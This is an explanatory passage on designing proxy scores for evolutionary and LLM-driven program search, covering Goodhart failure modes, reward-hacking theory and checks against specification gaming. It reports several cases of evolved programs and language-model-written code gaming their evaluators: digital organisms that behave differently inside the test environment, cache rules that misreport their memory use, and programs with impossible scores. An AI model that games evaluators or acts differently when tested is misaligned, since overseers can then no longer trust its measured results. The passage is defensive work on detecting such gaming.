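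The limit can matter in reinforcement learning too. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with a final potential of zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, so comparing returns gives the agent no lasting guidance. It considers keeping the final potential and giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

Zeroing the final potential can also create strange incentives during an episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the agent dies if it steps into lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that the farthest point has a potential of −1. When the agent is halfway to the goal, stepping into lava raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and immediately earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying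 and reaching the goal earn the same total from the added rewards, but an agent that learns step by step may take some time to find out that the lava is bad.

For evolution, then, the designer has to keep a non-zero final potential, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. The fitness function M·T(x) + Φ(s_L) still ranks every pass above every failure if M exceeds the range of Φ. Among the failures, selection favours higher Φ, which may lead the search to a dead end.

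One lesson from the bicycle does apply to evolution, which is that fitness should measure the net change rather than the sum of the gains. A robot that shuttles back and forth at one metre per second for thirty seconds makes no net progress but accumulates 15 metres of approach, compared with 10 for a robot that drives to the lamp and stops.

When a candidate is rewarded for an event such as picking up a cylinder, the designer can limit the reward to once per trial, as Avida did for each logic function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour ranks first, and that a bonus at every step can favour candidates that delay finishing the task.

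### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from the goal

The potential can still be a poor guide after loops are removed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They model selection as a person accepting only options that score above some threshold on the measure. They mention evolution as another form of selection pressure, in which the options selected in one generation affect which ones are likely to appear in the next.

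Regressional failure happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. Suppose a candidate's proxy score is P = C + E, where C is how close it is to the target and E is the proxy's error. Selecting for a high P also selects for a high E.

Suppose a candidate's proxy score, P, is the sum of its real closeness to the target, C, and an error, E. If C and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, then P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is on average about 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 above the mean. Since C and E vary equally, each contributes half of this on average, or 2.29. The winner is therefore about 2.29 better than average in real closeness, while the candidate that is truly closest would be about 3.24 better.

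The winner's expected closeness depends on the size of the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's proxy score above average | Real closeness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The worst proxy in the table gives the highest winning score, so a high score doesn't show that a proxy is good. Running the winner again doesn't expose the error either, because the error repeats whenever the same candidate is evaluated, while evaluator noise changes from run to run. If the proxy overrates robots that sit near the glass, it overrates them every time.

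Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls this the most benign of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid. In every row of the table, the candidate with the highest proxy score is still the best choice available and is better than average.

That reassurance depends on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that further optimisation can become harmful when the errors have a long tail. Suppose, for example, that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points, regardless of its closeness. A population of 1,000 then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such candidate. If it does, one of them wins, and its expected closeness is only average. If triggering the bug also tends to break the behaviour, the winner is on average worse than a random choice.

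Extremal failure occurs when selection moves the population into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds, as with Sims's towers. Among small, squat bodies, one that covers more ground in ten seconds is probably better at moving itself. In taller bodies, more of the speed can come from falling. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Measuring the first generation more carefully wouldn't have helped Sims much if it contained no tall bodies.

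Causal failure comes from intervening on the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose the fastest of the first lamp robots also tend to get closest to the lamp, because both speed and progress depend on not getting stuck in corners. The engineer notices the correlation and fits every robot with a stronger motor. Average speed rises, but the robots get stuck as often as before. Selecting the faster robots, without changing the motors, would have favoured controllers that avoid corners. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for interventions, so in evolution it is mainly a risk when a designer gives existing or new candidates a feature that seemed to go with success.

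In adversarial failure, another agent with a different goal responds to the measure. Evolving programs usually have no goals in the ordinary sense, but two selection processes can oppose each other in much the same way, as in one anecdote from Lehman and colleagues' collection.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

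Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. Organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and later a 50% chance of copying itself faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

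Of the three failures, this was a faulty test, since it accepted organisms that it should have removed. Ordinary selection made the process adversarial by favouring whatever got past each new version of the test, without any organism having to plan.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The same incident can also fit several categories. For example, the toppling poles were extreme designs, but Krcah's second measure also favoured them by rewarding one block for moving away from the ground. The categories are most useful to a designer as a list of things to look for.

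### Before anyone has seen a success

People who use a proxy usually have some data on both the proxy and the goal. An employer who selects applicants by a test, for example, can later compare their scores with how well they did the job. When no candidate has passed the target test, the designer can't make this comparison, because T is zero for every candidate and P can't be correlated with a quantity that doesn't vary.

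The table of winners above requires knowing how large the error is relative to real closeness. If 50 of the first 1,000 candidates had passed, the designer could check whether most of them were in the top half by proxy score. With no passes, the designer can't tell from the results whether the proxy ranks the failures perfectly or backwards, and has to rely on an argument about the task or on a similar task that someone has already solved.

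*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests selecting on one proxy and using another, with independent errors, to estimate how good the winner really is. That is good advice, but when no candidate has succeeded yet, it is hard to tell whether the errors are independent. Two measures from the same designer may share a mistake. Straight-line distance and the brightness of the light reaching the robot could both give a high score to a robot stuck behind the sheet of glass.

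The first success shows that the search can reach the target, but it comes from a population that P has already shaped, so it tells the designer little about the candidates that P removed. The relationship between P and the target may also change later. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes cases in reinforcement learning where the true reward first rises along with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps improving.

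### Is there a proxy that is safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy can ever be safe however hard a search optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two reward functions. The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies equal returns when one has a higher true return.

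In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 point for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable with respect to the true reward, meaning that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 point for the attic and 2 for the others.

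Their main result is that if the robot can choose any policy, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities, the only unhackable pairs are those in which the two rewards rank all policies identically or one reward gives every policy the same return. The same holds if the policies are limited to nearly optimal ones, or to nearly deterministic ones.

A policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, with later visits counting for less. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions and the available policies fill a region with no gaps, then somewhere inside that region a small change to the policy always raises one return and lowers the other.

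The result assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires policies that can vary continuously, because Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that neither gives all policies the same return nor repeats the true ranking.

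The more hopeful result may apply to evolution on a computer, since a program of limited length has only finitely many versions. Its proof shows that a safe proxy exists, but not how to find one or whether it would guide a search.

The rule M·T + P can be unhackable with respect to T and still fail to find the target behaviour. If every candidate either passes or fails T, the rule is unhackable because it never ranks a failure above a pass. But a search that uses it can keep producing robots that get stuck against the glass indefinitely. These robots all have T = 0, so no ranking of them by P can contradict T. Unhackability prevents P from outweighing T, but it doesn't prevent the search from stalling or correct a test that accepts the wrong behaviour.

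The rule also loses this property when T is a success rate that can take any value. For any fixed M, a robot that succeeds 50.0% of the time can outrank one that succeeds 50.1% of the time if its proxy score is high enough and the gap in success is small enough. This error would rarely matter in practice. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one and does not account for how likely a search is to find either policy. They report that Pan and colleagues optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

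A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, compares the optimised policy with a reference policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, the definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that optimises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

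This works well for improving a system that already performs acceptably, but not for a search in which every initial candidate fails a yes-or-no test. If the reference is the first generation, its true reward is always zero, so the correlation is undefined and no later candidate can do worse. By this standard, a run that ends with a thousand robots parked against the glass is no worse than the first generation, even though it has used its entire budget.

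## Checking the proxy before, during and after a run

If every initial candidate fails, the population can't show whether a proxy leads towards the target behaviour. The designer can still test the proxy on candidates whose quality is already known. These include candidates that are certain to be worthless, such as a program that returns nothing, and candidates that solve an easier version of the task.

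### Score the candidates that do nothing

The quickest check takes a few minutes before the run, when the designer puts an empty candidate, a constant one and a few hundred random ones through the evaluator. All of them should fail the target test. If a candidate that does nothing scores well on the proxy, evolution will probably find it, because deleting code is an easy mutation.

This check would have caught the sorting program that passed its tests by returning an empty list. It can also expose mistakes in the set-up of a trial. For example, if the engineer gives a point for each second near the lamp and starts each robot at a random place in the room, a robot that never moves scores the full 30 points whenever it starts within a metre of the lamp.

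Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved policies for discarding entries from a language model's KV cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of one) in the prompt, so long prompts fill a lot of memory. They scored each policy by how well the model did on a benchmark after the eviction. One mutation deleted the code that limited how many tokens a policy could keep, so the policy kept everything and received an artificially high score.

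In their other results, one model scored 95.8 with its full cache on prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while the best policy they eventually found scored 84.6 after discarding 88% of the entries. A policy that discards nothing should therefore beat every policy that discards entries, unless the evaluator checks how much each policy keeps.

Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator check the output before scoring it. If a policy picks individual tokens, its output is valid only if it contains exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. They added this rule after the incident, but running the obvious trivial policy, "keep everything", once beforehand would have shown that the check was missing.

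### Plant a solution and damage it

The next check is the test for deception from an earlier section. The designer takes a working solution to an easier task and undoes it step by step. Suppose the target is a circuit that takes three strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever all three agree. The easier version, with two strings, is EQU, which takes five nand operations. The designer writes that circuit by hand and confirms that it passes the target test, then removes the last operation, takes the output of the one before it, and repeats this until no operations are left.

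The table compares two proxies on the damaged circuits. The first counts correct output bits, and the second is the reward Avida gave for each function.

| Operations left | Function it computes | Correct bits out of 32, on average | Avida's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | EQU | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | XOR | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | OR_N | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | OR_N, with A and B swapped | 24 | 4 |
| 1 | NAND | 8 | 2 |
| 0 | None (prints only 0s) | 16 | 1 |

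The count of correct bits again ranks XOR last, although XOR is only one operation short of EQU. A designer who compared only the complete circuit, which scores 32, with the empty one, which scores 16, might have been satisfied with this measure. Avida's reward never rises as the damage gets worse, although it has a small plateau in the middle.

Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed a single number for this relationship in 1995, the fitness-distance correlation. For n candidates, let fᵢ be the score of candidate i and dᵢ its distance from the nearest known solution, counted in mutations. With averages f̄ and d̄ and standard deviations s_f and s_d, the correlation is

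r = [(1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(dᵢ − d̄)] / (s_f × s_d)

If higher scores are better, the ideal r is −1, because the score then falls steadily with distance. Jones and Forrest took values of −0.15 or below to indicate an easy problem and values of 0.15 or above to indicate a misleading one. On a plateau, where all the scores tie, s_f is zero and r is undefined.

Over the six circuits in the table, r is −0.87 for Avida's reward and −0.25 for the count of correct bits. Both proxies look acceptable by the usual thresholds, but the count of correct bits penalises the last step before success more than any other. The scores themselves are therefore worth checking as well as the correlation.

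The correlation can mislead more seriously when it comes from random candidates. Suppose the target is a string of 20 1s, and the score is the number of 1s, except that strings with 16 to 19 of them score zero. Over all 20-bit strings, r is about −0.85, which looks excellent. But a search that reaches 15 ones has to flip the five remaining 0s at once, which takes the (1+1) EA about 7 million evaluations on average, even though there are only about a million possible strings. The gap barely affects the correlation because fewer than 1% of strings fall into it.

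The correlation can also make an easy function look deceptive, as with the "ridge" functions that Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith described in 1998. In a 20-bit version, a string scores its number of 0s, unless it consists of some 1s followed only by 0s, in which case it scores 20 plus its number of 1s. A random sample will almost certainly miss those strings and give r = +1, the worst possible value. But the search removes 1s until it reaches the ridge, then adds them back from left to right, and finishes in little more than a thousand evaluations.

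Damaging a planted solution exposes the gap in the first function immediately, since one wrong bit drops the score from 20 to 0. On the ridge, the order of the damage matters. Changing a random 1 to a 0 usually drops the score from 40 to 1, but removing 1s from the right gives 39, 38, 37 and so on. Because one good route is enough for a search, the designer should try several orders, starting with the reverse of the order in which a search might build the solution.

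The main weakness of planting is that the easier task may not resemble the harder one. A proxy that works for two strings could fail for three, just as success with seven touching cylinders didn't settle the case of eight. A bad result on the easier task is more useful than a good one, because we rarely have reason to expect the proxy to do better on the harder task.

### Ask for criticism of the score

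The designer can also have someone else look for loopholes before the run starts. The developers of AlphaEvolve's interface automated this by having a language model compare the planned evaluator with a list of loopholes that the team had met before. The user also tries out the evaluator and the starting program in a short test run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments with this interface over three months.

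The study describes the criticism as effective at finding common loopholes in advance, but specification gaming was still common once evolution began. One program redefined the length of a list, which is hard to anticipate from past cases. A mathematician said "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

This is fairly weak evidence of how much the criticism helps. The study didn't report how many loopholes the criticism caught or missed, had no comparison group without criticism, and was done largely by the people who built the system. But a full experiment can take thousands of calls to a language model over several days, so a check that takes a few calls doesn't need to catch much to be worthwhile.

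The test run is limited because it uses the starting program, which has not been through selection and so is unlikely to exploit the evaluator. Running the trivial and damaged candidates at the same stage would test the score on a much wider range of inputs.

### Record the proxy and the target separately

Once the run begins, the population moves away from what the designer tested. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, illustrate this danger with green fluorescent protein, which glows under blue or ultraviolet light. Biologists had already measured the brightness of many variants. The proxy was a model, based on variants close to the natural one, that predicted brightness from a protein's sequence. A search then used the model to look for brighter variants over a wider range.

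As the search moved away from the sequences behind the model, the proxy score rose to about 5.6, while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. A plot of the proxy alone would have shown steady improvement. This is what the previous section called an extremal failure, since the model may well have been accurate near the natural protein. This one example used a single fixed proxy, so it doesn't show how often such a collapse happens.

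To notice when the proxy and the target diverge, the designer has to log them separately. If measuring the target for every candidate would take too much time or compute, a few candidates per generation may be enough. Some should be the highest scorers on the proxy, because they are about to become parents. Others should be drawn at random from the population, because the highest scorers tend to be those the proxy overrates. It also helps to log how far the population has moved from the candidates on which the designer checked the proxy.

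A yes-or-no target test can't show progress until a candidate passes it, so the designer can leave one intermediate measure out of the fitness function and only record it. In the lamp task, the engineer could reward time spent near the lamp and record the length of the shortest clear route from the robot to the lamp. If the robots start parking against the glass, the score climbs while the route stays several metres long. The drawback is that the search can't use the recorded measure.

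People can also check the proxy by looking at the candidates. The mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study judged progress from pictures of the mathematical objects the evolved programs produced and from the shape of the score curve, and seldom by reading the programs, which could be more than a thousand lines long. Visual inspection works when a fake solution looks wrong, which may be true of a badly packed set of circles but not of a protein sequence.

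### Revise the evaluator against real measurements

Liu and colleagues propose correcting the proxy throughout the search. Their system, Janus, is for tasks where each real evaluation takes a lot of time or money, such as a long simulation or a laboratory test. A language model writes both the candidate programs and small evaluator programs that predict how well the candidates will do. Janus fits the numbers in each evaluator to the real results so far, then ranks the evaluators mainly by how well their top choices match the best candidates in those results.

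Janus uses the evaluators only to choose which candidates get a real evaluation. A candidate can't become a parent until it has had one, so a wrong prediction wastes a measurement but doesn't put a bad program into the population. Each new result raises or lowers the weight of the evaluators that recommended the candidate. Janus occasionally sends a candidate to the real evaluation without ranking it, in case all the evaluators underrate the same kind of program.

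The experiments covered five design tasks, with three runs of each method. The table compares Janus with a search that evolved only the candidate programs. It gives the number of real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of that simpler search's final improvement.

| Task | Without evolved evaluators | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of batteries | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 |
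| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59%. Liu and colleagues tested whether revising the evaluators mattered by switching this step off on two of the tasks. The final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network task and from 656% to 430% on the optical one, though individual runs of the optical task varied a lot.

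Another of their comparisons is relevant to the fitness-distance correlation. When Janus chose evaluators by how well they ranked all past candidates, rather than mainly by their top choices, the optical improvement fell from 656% to 405%. An evaluator can have a good overall correlation because it separates mediocre candidates from terrible ones, but still rank the few likely parents wrongly.

The five tasks did not include the protein, so nobody has shown that Janus would have prevented that failure. The "real" evaluations in the experiments were simulations, so Janus would have learned to predict a faulty simulator as readily as a sound one. All five tasks also gave graded results. If the only real measurement is a pass-or-fail test that every candidate fails, every result is the same and the evaluators have nothing to fit. A designer with a bootstrap problem would first need to find a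 property that varies among the failures and is worth measuring for real, such as the brightness of a protein that is still too dim to use.

### Review candidates before they become parents

A search can also reject suspicious candidates one at a time, to keep a single faulty program with an enormous score from taking over the population. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, built a system called Vesper to prevent this. After the evaluator has scored a program, a second language model reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags can't become parents.

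Vesper was tested on a standard packing problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best known sums are about 2.636. Without the reviewer, the stronger of two models produced programs with recorded scores above 10 billion. When the reviewer was used, it flagged between 8% and 17% of that model's programs, depending on the settings, and none of the weaker model's.

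Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. This is plausible, but they compared two models on one task, with two runs per condition.

The reviewer's benefit to the search is less clear. The best results reported for the runs without a reviewer exclude every score above 3. On that basis, the stronger model's best valid score was 2.63599 both with and without the reviewer. The weaker model did slightly worse with the reviewer. Reviewing used up part of a fixed budget, so the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs.

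A simple calculation would have been enough to reject the most extreme scores here. The circles can't cover more than the area of the square, so their radii add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any higher score must be an error. A limit like this takes almost no effort to enforce, and the designer can often work one out even when the best solution is unknown. But it wouldn't catch a program that exploits the evaluator to score 2.7, which a reviewer might notice.

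The experiments didn't measure how many exploits this reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected, so its reliability is unknown. In one condition it flagged an average of 92 programs per run. If it caught 95% of the exploits, about five others got through, and one with a huge score would be enough to take over the run. Wrong rejections could also do harm by removing good solutions, which may look suspicious if they are unusual. A designer can estimate both error rates by planting known exploits and known legitimate solutions among the programs under review.

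### Test the winner on fresh cases

A candidate that survives selection has done well on the cases the evaluator used, but it may do poorly on others. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, which included exploiting loopholes in conditions that the code checked only at discrete points and exploiting unreliable answers from cheap language models. They add that the search sometimes drifts toward stable, trivial solutions, and that the evaluator's design strongly influenced the quality of the results.

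A check at discrete points can miss violations between them. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all of these points and −1 halfway between them. If the search selected this function, testing it at 0.05 would reveal the violation. Testing at points the search has never used is much more informative here than repeating the original test.

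The test conditions can also be too narrow. An earlier cache policy that Poudel and colleagues evolved scored 85.5 when it had to discard 12% of the entries. When they tried other settings, it fell about 20 points behind existing methods at 25% and about 40 points behind at 83%. They then moved the search to the harder setting and gave the programs different measurements. The new starting policy scored about 91.2 there before any evolution, and evolution added only 0.2, so the changes they made after the failed test produced a far bigger gain than the search that followed.

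Bérczi (2026) ran into several of these problems in about eleven AlphaEvolve experiments, described in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*. Mathematicians try to remove singularities, the points where a shape defined by equations has a corner or crosses itself, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that keeps falling. No general function of this kind is known in the setting Bérczi studied. AlphaEvolve searched for one in a simplified simulator.

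In the first few runs, some programs used the data to measure how far the process had run. For example, one available number counted certain objects that the process had created so far. A rank that falls whenever this count rises will fall as the process continues, whether or not the shape is getting simpler. Bérczi restricted the inputs to a fixed list of measurements of the current stage. He also had the evaluator run each function twice on the same input and reject it if the answers differed.

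Running the function twice on the same input detects hidden memory and randomness. It doesn't detect a counter in the input that acts as a clock, because the function reads the same value and gives the same answer both times. The only way to prevent this is to leave such information out of the input, but it isn't always obvious what to exclude. Bérczi deliberately kept some measurements that reflect earlier blow-ups, since the known mathematical methods also use such information.

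The later runs produced a function with whole-number ranks and no violations on any of the 71 test singularities. Bérczi then used another language model to look for a counterexample and found one outside the test set. Bérczi added it and other difficult cases to the test set, bringing the total to 100, and restarted the search from the old function. About four hours later, AlphaEvolve had produced a new function with no violations on any of the 100.

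Bérczi chose the 100 cases by hand and the search selected functions for passing them, so a perfect score doesn't suggest a failure rate below about 3%, as the earlier section's rule for runs of identical results normally would. Bérczi presents the general claim as a conjecture. The counterexample is the more instructive result, because someone had to look for it outside the set the search was using.

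It is therefore best to keep some cases entirely out of the search. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing how well language models can improve the software around an AI agent. The model sees its results on 160 tasks while it works. When it has finished, the evaluators freeze the software and score it on 448 others. This protection lasts only until the designer adjusts the search in response to the final score, because the final tasks then become part of the selection.

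For a mathematical result, a proof can replace further testing. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction on a grid where arithmetic wraps around. They scored each program on many grid sizes. When a construction did well, another AI system derived a formula for its size, which they compared with the measured sizes. In one case, a third system turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check. The constructions in four dimensions were too complicated for this, so the mathematicians checked those proofs by hand.

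### Enforce every rule the score assumes

Every evaluator relies on assumptions, and testing on fresh cases won't reveal a violated assumption if the evaluator relies on the same ones each time. For example, in *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a language model evolved rules for deciding what to remove from a computer cache, which stores recently used data for quick access. A simulator scored each rule by how often the cache held the data that a program requested.

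Each rule could store notes about every object in the cache and had to report how much memory those notes took. The simulator relied on these reports, but several rules, including the best one, reported 16 bytes per object and used as many as 40. The simulator therefore let more objects into the cache than would fit, and the rules scored better than they should have.

The effect depends on the size of the objects. If each one is 100 bytes long, the simulator counts 116 bytes for an object that takes 140, so the cache holds about a fifth more than it should. With objects of 4,000 bytes, the excess is only about 0.6%. After Dwivedula and colleagues corrected the reports by hand, the best rule still beat a simple first-in, first-out cache by between 1.2% and 13.7%, so the search had found something useful, although the original scores exaggerated the benefit.

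The evaluator should measure everything the score depends on, including memory, time and the number of items kept, and never accept the candidate's own figures. A designer can find unchecked assumptions by listing everything a real user of the solution would insist on, then looking for the line of code that checks each item.

Even careful measurement can miss some violations. Dwivedula and colleagues also let a coding agent edit the simulator's code in ten separate attempts. Four of the resulting rules changed internal counters that they should only have read, and another contained a memory error that never occurred during testing. The eventual system, Vulcan, avoids such problems by having the language model write only a small decision function, in a language without pointers or unlimited loops, while trusted code manages memory and keeps the statistics.

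### When stricter checks flatten the score

All these rules make the start of a search harder. Each new requirement is another way for a candidate to fail, and if every candidate fails, the search is back on a plateau. Bérczi's first evaluator required the rank to fall at every blow-up. Almost every function broke this rule somewhere, so the search discarded promising functions along with the rest and made hardly any progress.

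Limits on what candidates may contain can have a similar effect. Before building Vulcan, Dwivedula and colleagues tried letting the language model choose only among eight objects that an existing rule had already picked for removal. This prevented every violation of the simulator's rules. But the best result improved on the first-in, first-out cache by only 0.05% to 7.76%, compared with 0.04% to 7.53% for the existing rule alone.

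The usual reply is to guide the search with a loose score and accept a result only if it passes a strict test. The score during the search can subtract a penalty for each violation, as it did for the sets of whole numbers in an earlier section:

S(x) = P(x) − λ × (number of violations)

where λ is the size of the penalty. The designer runs the strict test alongside it and saves every candidate that passes, even if others have a higher S. The touching cylinders worked like this, with a smooth loss to guide the search and an exact arrangement as the goal. Janus separates the two roles in a different way, since its evaluators suggest candidates and only a real measurement can admit them.

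One of the mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. AlphaEvolve quickly found an ordinary answer, but had no measure of whether its later attempts were getting closer to using one slice fewer. The team suggested giving partial credit to sets of slices that missed a few edges, with a high penalty for each missed edge. Some users also tracked the best score with no violations.

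The mathematician's reservation was that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", which is the main weakness of loose guidance. A set of slices that misses one edge may have nothing in common with a set that misses none, and the search could use its whole budget improving near misses that never become solutions. Raising λ during the run may help, as may damaging a known solution to see whether near misses of that kind score well. If still no candidate passes the strict test, the search is stranded and the designer needs a different proxy.

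Bérczi's final score gave a function 2 points for each singularity it handled without violations and subtracted at most 1 point for each one it didn't. Solving another case therefore always raised the score more than any improvement on a single unsolved one. But a function that made large gains on three unsolved cases could outscore one that had solved an extra case. In the rule M·T + P, a larger M prevents this.

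A rule can safely become a penalty only if breaking it doesn't raise the score. Missing an edge just leaves the task unfinished, but keeping extra tokens makes a cache policy score higher. In the tests by Poudel and colleagues, the best policy scored 84.6 when it kept 12% of the cache and 91.2 when it kept 17%, a gain of about 1.3 points for each extra percent. With a penalty of 1 point per percent, exceeding the limit would still have raised the score. A penalty of 2 points would have been enough for that policy in that range, but a worse policy might gain more from each extra token. Poudel and colleagues started from a working policy, so they lost little by rejecting violations outright.

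The strict test is sometimes stricter than the designer needs. Bérczi had required the rank to fall at every step, but relaxed this to require only that the process reach a new lowest rank at least once in every five steps. This is still enough to prove that the process ends, because the ranks are lists of five whole numbers that can't keep falling forever. With the weaker requirement, the search could make progress.
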